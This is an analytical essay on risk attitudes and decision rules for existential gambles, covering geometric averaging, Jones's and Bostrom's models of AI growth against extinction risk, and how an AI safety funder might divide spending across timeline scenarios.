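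A geometric averager who scores the end of the world at zero refuses the button, but she would refuse it at any odds. Supporters of ergodicity economics offer a more selective reason to refuse. They accept expected value for one-off gambles and for gains that are added together. When a repeated gamble multiplies everything and can end in ruin, they look at what happens over time, which is that the world almost always ends. Someone who reasons this way can still hold that saving 20 lives is exactly twice as good as saving ten.

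Critics reply that this is ordinary risk aversion. A risk-neutral person should welcome the repeated game, because the rare surviving worlds are good enough to outweigh all the others. Someone who dislikes the game thinks that ending the world takes away more than doubling it adds, and expected utility theory can represent this preference. If her utility is the square root of the world's value, one press lowers her expected utility from 1 to 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, so she refuses to play even once.

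The ergodicity argument also leads to conflicting choices about the same gamble. Two presses, planned in advance, amount to a 26% chance of quadrupling the world's value and a 74% chance of ending it. Someone who uses expected value only for one-off gambles would accept that gamble as a single offer but refuse it as two presses.

If survival is all that matters, repeating a gamble doesn't change which option is better. Suppose a virus research programme has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction but removes a 2% annual chance of extinction from natural outbreaks. After ten years, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with the programme and an 82% chance without it, so the programme is the better choice over ten years as well as over one. The choice is harder when people risk survival for something else, such as wealth.

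### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

In this model, being dead has a utility of zero. People in the United States value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is then worth 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Each additional year of running the AI adds 0.10 to this value but carries a 1% risk of extinction, an expected loss of 1% of the value. Running the AI is therefore worthwhile until 6 + ln c reaches 10. That takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative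 chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If the risk is 2% a year instead, the expected loss in the first year is 0.12, which exceeds the gain of 0.10, so society should shut the AI down at once.

Logarithmic utility can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, while a geometric averager who scores extinction at zero accepts no chance at all, because Jones's formula equates death with a small positive level of consumption. It gives death a utility of zero, which is also the utility of consuming e^(−6) of today's average, or about $100 a year. His calculation therefore amounts to averaging consumption geometrically and treating extinction as if everyone had to live on $100 a year. Measured this way, the 40-year gamble has a geometric expectation of about twice today's consumption.

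Under the same formula, the best choice can be to stop partway through a series of gambles. The economist Tyler Cowen once asked MacAskill about a button with a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending it. If the button doubled everyone's consumption instead, someone with Jones's logarithmic utility would press it once and stop, because the first press would raise expected utility from 6 to about 6.02 and a second would lower it to 5.98.

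Stronger risk aversion sharply lowers the acceptable risk. Economists often measure risk aversion by γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. When γ is 2, Jones's formula for the value of a year of life becomes 7 − 1/c. Today's value is still 6, but even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7. Society should then run the AI for only 4.5 years, at a 4% risk of extinction. When γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2%.

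In a second model, Jones calculates the highest extinction risk worth taking if society faces that risk only once and the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

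With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. Even cautious people accept large risks in the last column because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A lower chance of dying from disease can make up for an individual's higher chance of dying from AI. This reasoning treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, though Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of everyone dying worse.

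Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting for AI. If γ is 2, AI brings infinite consumption and death rates stay the same, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones discounts the future less, because extinction is then a greater loss. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. He holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

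### Paying to lower the risk

Society can also spend money to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%, that half of this risk is avoidable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. If people care only about themselves and γ is 2, they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

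The amount is large because US agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share to spend rises to 29.5%. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, counting only people alive today, and the best share averaged 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. The best share also falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective as in his main case.

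In the main case, the spending has about a 1-in-300 chance of preventing extinction. It is an almost certain loss for a fund that counts only its money, but it is insurance for the people whose lives are at risk.

### Longer lives against an early death

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers what would be best for people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping death rates as low as those of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

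Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die immediately, so Bostrom also models risk aversion about length of life. He takes values of γ between 0.15 and 0.35 from health economics, far below the value of 1 that gives logarithmic utility. At his middle value of 0.26, a person would need at least a 60% chance of success to bet her remaining years double or nothing. To live 1,400 more years instead of 40, she would accept up to a 93% chance of immediate death.

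Risk aversion makes more difference when people can wait for safety to improve, but the effect is still fairly small. Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by 10% a year. Life after a successful launch is twice as good, and people discount future years at 3%. By Bostrom's formulas, risk-neutral people should wait 6.7 years and launch at a 25% risk. Risk-averse people with γ at 0.26 should wait about 8.4 years and launch at a 21% risk.

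Geometric averaging can give opposite answers depending on whether a person counts her remaining years or her total lifespan. If she averages her remaining years, she will never agree to an immediate launch, because failure would leave her with zero years and make the whole average zero. A 30-year-old who averages her total lifespan would compare 70 years without superintelligence to a gamble between 30 and 1,430 years, and she would accept up to a 78% chance of death.

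In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that in many scenarios it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent. The calculation's largest omission is future generations, who would lose everything if the launch failed. In a reply to readers, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

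### When caution counts against survival

Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that, contrary to the usual assumption, a cautious person may not want to prevent extinction, because humanity might survive in misery.

He imagines four futures: a long and happy one, a long and mediocre one, extinction within a century, and a long future in which most people suffer terribly. The long miserable future is as bad as the long happy one is good, but a thousand times less likely. A donor can give to a Happy Future Fund, which makes survival slightly more likely, give to a Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. Because survival might go badly, each gift to the Happy Future Fund raises the probability of the miserable future a third as much as it raises the probability of the happy one. Giving to the Happy Future Fund still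 has the highest expected value.

Pettigrew then replaces expected utility with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The person starts with the value of the worst outcome and, for each step up to a better one, adds the improvement multiplied by R(x), where x is the chance of doing at least that well. If R(x) = x, the result is expected utility. If R(x) = x^1.5, the person is moderately risk-averse and values an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species or none about the same as seeing 35 for certain.

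In Pettigrew's example, this donor gives the happy future a weight of one in a billion, although its probability is one in a million. A small increase in the probability of the happy future counts for a thousandth as much to her as an equal increase in the probability of the miserable one. The Happy Future Fund therefore looks worse than doing nothing, and the Quiet End Foundation looks best. With his numbers, even an exponent of 1.08 would turn her against the Happy Future Fund.

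Pettigrew extends the argument to donors who don't mind risk. Suppose eight roped climbers reach a dangerous stretch where one fall could badly injure them all. The leader must decide without consulting the others, but knows that five of them would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them when there is a risk of harm. If he is right, even donors who don't mind risk should act cautiously on behalf of future people.

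Pettigrew considers several ways to resist the argument, including rejecting Buchak's theory or holding that art and science make a happy future better in a way that nothing in the miserable future offsets. His list of options is also too short, because a fund that reduced the risk of the miserable future as much as the Quiet End Foundation does, but without hastening extinction, would do better. So the argument is a stronger reason to improve the future than to end it.

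Here, the result of Harwood's repaired rule depends on which future counts as zero. The rule can't evaluate the miserable future if extinction is set at zero, but it favours the Quiet End Foundation if the miserable future is set at zero.

### Few rounds left

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*‘Sock puppets’*, *Forbes Australia*, November 2026). If he is right, a funder who makes grants once a year may have only three rounds left.

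Garrabrant lists short deadlines among the reasons people around him have moved away from geometric averaging. With few bets left, the Kelly bettor may never reach the long run in which she almost surely gets ahead. People also have less reason to try things just to learn from them, and cooperation is harder to sustain when they know the game is about to end. A single approaching event that determines the rest of the future has the same effect, even if the world doesn't end.

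He replies that his argument from fairness between possible selves applies even to a single bet. He adds that if evolution and experience have trained people to think geometrically, switching to an unfamiliar rule in the last round may lead them to make more mistakes. The first reply won't persuade a donor whose possible selves all want to save as many lives as possible. The second is a good reason to distrust clever calculations, but it doesn't show that the geometric average is the right goal.

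A short deadline weakens the argument from long-run growth. If the safety fund made its 1% bet once a year for three years, it would have only about a 3% chance of winning even once. But a funder can still make many bets before the deadline by making many grants in the same year. And someone who values money logarithmically chooses the same Kelly stake in the last round as in the first, so the deadline gives her no reason to bet everything.

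### When failure is the default

Expecting to lose can be a better reason to take long shots. Suppose a group has $10 million, and preventing a disaster would cost $100 million. Without a bet, the disaster is certain. Betting all the money at 9 to 1 with a 5% chance of winning would halve the group's expected wealth, but it would raise the chance of preventing the disaster from zero to 5%. If the group has no other use for the money, it should take the bet. Card players call this playing to your outs, which means playing as if you will draw the cards you need.

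Garrabrant replies that people who think everything is doomed should be careful not to make things worse. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so its best hope is that they are wrong, in which case their drastic gambles are dangerous.

Suppose a researcher is 90% confident in a gloomy view, which gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, and 10% confident in a hopeful view, which gives it an 80% chance. A drastic plan would raise the chance from 1% to 2% under the gloomy view but lower it from 80% to 70% under the hopeful one. Without the plan, the overall chance of survival is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9%. With the plan, it is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 70% = 8.8%. The plan is therefore a slight mistake, even though it doubles the chance of survival under the view she thinks is more likely.

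In 2022, Yudkowsky, who thought humanity was very likely doomed, proposed measuring success by the log-odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising p from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70, as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, so people can make visible progress even when survival remains unlikely. Yudkowsky called this "dying with dignity" and meant it partly as a guard against wishful thinking. People who feel doomed are tempted to assume some lucky break and plan only for the world in which it happens.

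Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but finds the idea of dying with dignity depressing and demotivating. He thinks people will improve humanity's chances more if they look for ways to win. That may be better for morale, as long as they remember that winning might depend on their pessimism being wrong.

Ranking plans by log-odds gives the same order as ranking them by probability if one first calculates each plan's overall chance of survival. Averaging the log-odds across different views can change the order. The researcher's drastic plan adds 0.70 to the log-odds of survival on the gloomy view and subtracts 0.54 on the hopeful one. Weighted by her confidence in each view, the average is a gain of 0.58, even though the plan lowers humanity's overall chance of survival.

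### A sure 1% or a coin flip

Taking the geometric mean of the chances themselves leads to a similar mistake. Suppose a planner applies Harwood's rule to humanity's chance of survival and must choose between two plans. The first gives a 1% chance of survival. The second gives a 3% chance if a fair coin lands heads and no chance if it lands tails.

The second plan gives humanity an overall chance of survival of 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 0% = 1.5%. But the geometric average of the two chances is √(3% × 0%) = 0, so a planner who averages them this way chooses the first plan and gives up a third of that 1.5% chance.

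The zero is only part of the problem. If tails left a 0.3% chance instead, the overall chance would be 1.65%, but the geometric average would be about 0.95%, still below 1%.

Preferring the first plan is an error in a one-off choice. Humanity either survives or doesn't, and a 3% chance is only an intermediate step towards one of those outcomes. The first plan is like drawing from an urn of 200 balls in which two mean survival, and the second is like drawing from an urn of 200 in which three do. The fact that a coin toss helped to fill the second urn gives someone who wants to survive no reason to prefer the first.

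The "sure" 1% could also be a gamble itself. Perhaps the first plan relies on a theory with a 1% chance of being true, and humanity will certainly survive if it is true and certainly die if it is false. Described that way, the plan also has a geometric average of zero. A planner who averages chances geometrically can therefore change her ranking by describing the same plan in more detail.

The second plan still gives better odds when the choice is repeated. If humanity had to survive two such dangers, with a separate coin toss each time, its chance of surviving both would be 1 in 10,000 under the first plan and 2.25 in 10,000 under the second.

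Forecasters sometimes have good reason to average odds geometrically, but for a different purpose, which is to combine experts' forecasts. Suppose one expert gives humanity a 1% chance of survival (odds of 1 to 99) and another gives it 20% (odds of 1 to 4). The geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 20, which is a probability of 4.8%, while the ordinary average of the probabilities is 10.5%.

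This method fits well with Bayes' rule. If both experts learn something that is twice as likely in worlds where humanity survives, each doubles their odds, and so the pooled odds double. The ordinary average of their probabilities doesn't generally behave this way. One weakness of the method is that a single expert who says 0% can override everyone else.

The experts' numbers are competing estimates of the same chance, and a forecaster pools them to decide what probability to believe. The 3% and 0% in the coin example are the chances in two situations that the planner knows are equally likely, so she has nothing left to estimate. The same would be true of the experts if she were sure that exactly one of them was right but had no idea which, and she should then believe 10.5%.

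## Dividing AI safety effort between scenarios

A funder who has settled on probabilities for several futures still has to decide how much to spend on each. Suppose she considers three scenarios, called short, medium and long timelines, which differ in how long AI takes to transform the world. She can spend money on any of them, but assume for now that money meant for one scenario does good only if that scenario happens.

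Each scenario has a probability p, an influence v, and a share x of the budget. Its influence is the good that the whole budget would do if it went to that scenario and the scenario came true.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Influence v | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| p × v | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

With linear returns, a share x does v × x units of good, so the expected good is

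p₁v₁x₁ + p₂v₂x₂ + p₃v₃x₃ = 1.2x₁ + 1.0x₂ + 0.3x₃.

Moving 1% of the budget from the medium scenario to the short one adds 0.002 units, no matter how much she has already moved. She should therefore put everything on the scenario with the largest p × v.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, and she maximizes the sum of p × v × ln x. At the best split, the slope of each term, p × v / x, is equal, because otherwise she could gain by moving a dollar between scenarios. Each share is therefore proportional to p × v, which gives 1.2/2.5 = 48% to short, 40% to medium and 12% to long.

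Power-law returns lie between logarithmic and linear returns. If a share x of the effort does v × x^a units of good in a scenario with probability p, with a between 0 and 1, the slope of expected good is a × pv × x^(a − 1). The best split makes these slopes equal across scenarios, so x is proportional to (pv)^(1/(1 − a)). The exponent approaches 1 as a approaches 0, and the shares approach those for logarithmic returns. As a approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and nearly all the effort goes to the scenario with the largest pv.

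A funder who maximizes the geometric expectation of the good she does, v × x, maximizes

Σ pᵢ ln(vᵢxᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln vᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ.

She can't change the first sum. The second is highest when each scenario's share of effort equals its probability, so influence doesn't affect the best division, just as the bookmaker's odds don't affect the best bets in Kelly's horse race.

| Rule | Short | Medium | Long |
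|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, linear returns | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value, power law with a = 0.8 | 71.3% | 28.6% | 0.1% |
| Expected value, square-root returns | 56.9% | 39.5% | 3.6% |
| Expected value, logarithmic returns | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Geometric expectation of the good done | 20% | 50% | 30% |

In the last two rows, logarithmic returns weight each scenario by probability times influence, while the geometric rule weights it by probability alone. The two agree only if every scenario is equally influential. They are easy to confuse because both derivations contain ln x.

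If returns are linear, the geometric split produces 0.83 units of expected good, 31% less than the 1.2 from putting everything on short timelines. In return, the funder is sure to have spent something on whichever scenario occurs. The linear plan is also sensitive to her estimates. If the influence of short timelines were 4.9 instead of 6, the linear plan would put the whole budget on medium timelines, while the short share under logarithmic returns would fall only from 48% to 43%.

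### Averaging the whole future instead

The 20/50/30 split depends on averaging the good that the fund does. Suppose the funder averages the value of the whole future, which is worth W in every scenario without her help. The logarithm of the geometric expectation is then

Σ pᵢ ln(W + vᵢxᵢ) ≈ ln W + (p₁v₁x₁ + p₂v₂x₂ + p₃v₃x₃)/W,

as long as the fund's effect is small compared with W. The last term is the expected good divided by a constant, so the geometric rule again puts everything on short timelines.

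If W is 100, the all-short plan has an expected value of 101.2 and a geometric expectation of 101.17, while the 20/50/30 plan has 100.83 for both. Under the geometric rule, it is better to keep some money out of short timelines only when W is below 30. The budget could then improve the future by more than a fifth, and hardly any funder has that much power.

The two rules can still disagree if the scenarios have different starting values. The geometric rule divides each p × v by the value of that scenario's future, so it favours scenarios that would otherwise go worse. If the future were worth 130 with short timelines and 100 with medium ones, the geometric rule would move the whole budget to medium timelines.

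AI safety work mostly changes the chance of a good outcome, and in that case the two rules can agree exactly. Suppose only two final outcomes matter, a good one worth g and a bad one worth b, with g > b > 0. If q is the overall chance of the good one, the expected value is qg + (1 − q)b and the geometric expectation is g^q × b^(1 − q). Both rise with q, so under either rule the funder should spend wherever a dollar raises q most, even if her effect on q is large.

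### How likely are short timelines?

METR, which tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month around September 2027 and a working year about a year later.

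The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at this pace that would move a forecast date by only about four months.

It is less clear how well METR's tests predict real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the horizons extrapolated from the tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's doubling rate. Naam also finds the gap is growing.

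Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from recent evidence in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect that sometime in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, AI systems doing research will be worth more to a company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

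Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which by their account put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important input to the forecast.

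In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argued that most people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of AI timelines, rather than favor short or long ones, because well-informed experts disagree so much. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He gave it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, which is close to the 20% in the example.

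Suppose the funder responds to the newer evidence by raising the probability of short timelines to 50% and lowering medium to 30% and long to 20%. The budget shares become 79/16/5 under logarithmic returns, and the geometric shares become 50/30/20. With linear returns, the plan doesn't change, because the whole budget was already on short timelines.

### How influential are they?

*Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's blog, gives numbers for both p and v. It argues that planners should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, and weight each period by how much they could affect those decisions. Its estimates of importance come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Its multipliers for leverage, which corresponds to influence here, are 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036 and one third after that.

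| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of important decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Weight in the post | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Linear returns | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric rule | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |

The post multiplies importance by leverage and rescales the products to sum to 100%. It then treats these weights as budget shares by comparing them with the field's current allocation. Dividing a budget this way amounts to assuming logarithmic returns. The geometric rule would set aside 40% of the budget for the period after 2036, when money has a ninth of the leverage it has before 2029.

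The post applies its weights to someone considering a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036. Judged by importance alone, the degree is slightly better: she would cover 45 points after finishing it, which the 40% gain raises to 63, compared with 60 if she started work now. With leverage included, the degree is worse, at about 60 compared with 87, because she would be studying during the period that counts most.

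The case for giving short timelines extra leverage is that few people are working on AI risk now, and that it is easier to plan for a world where today's companies and techniques still dominate. It is also easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse, because there will be time to switch only if AI arrives late. But the post derives its multipliers from a survey about a slightly different question and says they may be totally wrong. If the first multiplier were below 1.67 instead of 3, a funder with linear returns would move all funding to 2029–2032.

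Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives reasons to work on scenarios with longer timelines. Longer timelines give the field time to grow and to understand the problem better. They also affect how good the future is likely to be if humanity avoids an AI takeover. Taylor puts the chance of a near-best future, given no takeover, at 21% if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 and 27% if they do so by 2035. MacAskill's figures are 4.4% and 6.8%.

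Preventing a takeover is therefore worth about 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point on 2035 timelines should focus on 2027 only if she could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The estimates are lower for 2027 mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They fall again for 2045, mostly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence by then. Taylor and MacAskill admit that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

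Forethought recommends different focuses for different groups. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should probably focus on short timelines, where skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because there is little time before 2027 to build organizations that could use tens of billions of dollars well. People working to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should probably focus on 2045. A movement that used the same influence figures for both its money and its labour would therefore misallocate at least one of them.

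Growth can also change which scenario the linear plan funds, as interest did in the example with ten decades. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Suppose the funder's savings grow at 10% a year, and she would spend on the medium scenario after eight years and the long one after 18. Medium timelines then score 1.0 × 1.1⁸ = 2.1, ahead of long at 1.7 and short at 1.2, so under linear returns she puts everything into medium timelines. At 25%, long timelines score highest by a wide margin. Under logarithmic returns, the shares stay at 48/40/12 at both growth rates.

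### Plans that need time

Ord recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. But he thinks people already working on AI safety may be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it. He suspects they undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

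That is an expected-value argument. A writer who averaged her impact geometrically, and counted a book that came too late as worth zero, would never start. Ord opposes this kind of caution. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, describes choosing a plan to minimize regret rather than maximize impact as one of the mistakes on its list.

Long-term research may also have some value if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to AI systems doing research, which would otherwise rely more on their own judgment about what to study.

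Suppose that, because of such spillovers, a dollar aimed at one scenario does a fifth as much good in each of the others as a dollar aimed directly at them. The all-short plan's geometric expectation is then no longer zero, and the shares that maximize geometric expectation shift from 20/50/30 to 10/62.5/27.5. The medium scenario gains because it is the most likely, and money aimed at it now partly covers the other two. Someone who maximizes expected value with linear returns still puts everything on short timelines.

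### How fast returns diminish

Nobody has directly measured how the chance of success in AI safety grows with spending, so the case for any particular curve rests on indirect arguments. In *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt defended a logarithmic curve for problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose a solution is equally likely to cost $10–100 million, $100 million–$1 billion or $1–10 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending within that range then adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success, and an extra million dollars raises that chance about ten times as much when the field has spent $100 million as when it has spent $1 billion.

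Other research also suggests that progress takes more effort over time. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But that finding compares different decades, so it doesn't show what would happen if a funder doubled a budget this year.

Returns probably diminish faster with short timelines, if Forethought is right that the field couldn't absorb the money in time. With longer timelines, funders might be able to hire AI workers, and the thousandth copy of a good AI researcher is as skilled as the first. Suppose returns follow a square root in the short scenario and stay linear in the others. If x is the share of the budget spent on short timelines, the marginal return there is 0.6/√x, which falls to the medium scenario's 1.0 when x is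 36%. The best split is then 36% on short timelines, 64% on medium and nothing on long, so a funder can have good reason to spend most of her money on medium timelines even though short ones have the highest p × v.

Diminishing returns also affect when to spend. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled the tradeoff between letting invested money grow and the risk that AI arrives before funders use it. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%. Many forecasts of AI's arrival have since moved earlier, which would raise the best rate.

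### Hits-based giving

Within each scenario, a funder must also choose between safe grants and long shots. Holden Karnofsky set out the policy of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in *Hits-based Giving* (2016). He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few huge successes pay for many failures. He was willing to fund work that had more than a 90% chance of failing if its expected value was high enough.

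Making many independent grants reduces the risk of this policy, as it did for the safety fund with 100 companies. But if all the grants can succeed only under short timelines, which have a 20% probability, the funder has at least an 80% chance of achieving nothing, however many grants she makes.

In *How Can Risk Aversion Affect Your Cause Prioritization?* (2023), written for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy distinguished aversion to the worst outcomes, to making no difference and to unknown probabilities. Campaigns to get hens out of cages did well under nearly every type and degree of risk aversion she tried. The results for existential risk work depended more on the type, because aversion to the worst outcomes can favour it while aversion to making no difference counts against it.

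### Four reasons to diversify

People who divide their money between scenarios or causes often give several reasons for doing so. These reasons justify different shares, and they stop applying under different conditions.

Diminishing returns are a reason for the field as a whole to spread its money across scenarios, but a single donor may do better to concentrate hers. Suppose returns are logarithmic and other donors have already spent $100 million, split 70/25/5 between short, medium and long timelines. The good done by an extra million is proportional to p × v divided by current spending, which is 0.017 for short timelines, 0.040 for medium and 0.060 for long. A small donor would therefore do the most good by giving everything to the long scenario, even though it has the lowest p × v, because other donors have neglected it most.

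The chance to learn can justify spending on something that isn't yet the best bet. Suppose returns are linear and a funder thinks the influence of short timelines is equally likely to be 12 or zero. The average is 6, so she would spend everything on short timelines, for an expected 1.2 units of good. If she could first learn the true value by spending a tenth of the budget on a trial, she would do 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 units of good if it is 12, and 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 if it is zero, because she would switch to medium timelines. The average is 1.53, so the trial is worth its cost. It would be worth nothing if the result came after she had to spend the rest of the budget.

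**Moral uncertainty** is doubt about what matters, such as how to weigh animals against people or future people against present ones. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky proposed putting significant resources behind each worldview that Open Philanthropy found highly plausible. He relied partly on reasons other than moral uncertainty, arguing that returns within each cause diminish and that working on many causes builds knowledge the funder may need if its views change. But he also compared the policy to a bargain that people with different worldviews might strike in advance.

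The bargain matters when one worldview assigns enormous value to its own projects. Suppose a funder gives 90% credence to one worldview and 10% to another that assigns a million times as much value to the same amount of spending on its projects. Even with logarithmic returns, dividing the money in proportion to p × v gives the second worldview more than 99.99%, while dividing it in proportion to credence gives it 10%. Rethink Priorities built a similar rule, the "moral marketplace", into its Moral Parliament tool (2024), which lets each delegate in an imaginary parliament of worldviews spend an equal share of the budget.

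Ignoring v makes sense in that case because the worldviews may have no common unit of value, as with Alice's dollars and Bob's yen. It makes less sense for timelines, because a life saved in a short-timeline world is worth as much as one saved in a long-timeline world. If money saves six times as many lives in the short-timeline world, a funder who ignores v discards information she needs.

Geometric averaging gives a separate reason to diversify only to a funder who would still do so even if returns were linear, she had nothing left to learn and she was sure of her values. A funder who just wants to hold back some money from short timelines doesn't need it. With the original estimates and logarithmic returns, maximizing expected value already puts 52% of her budget on the other two scenarios.
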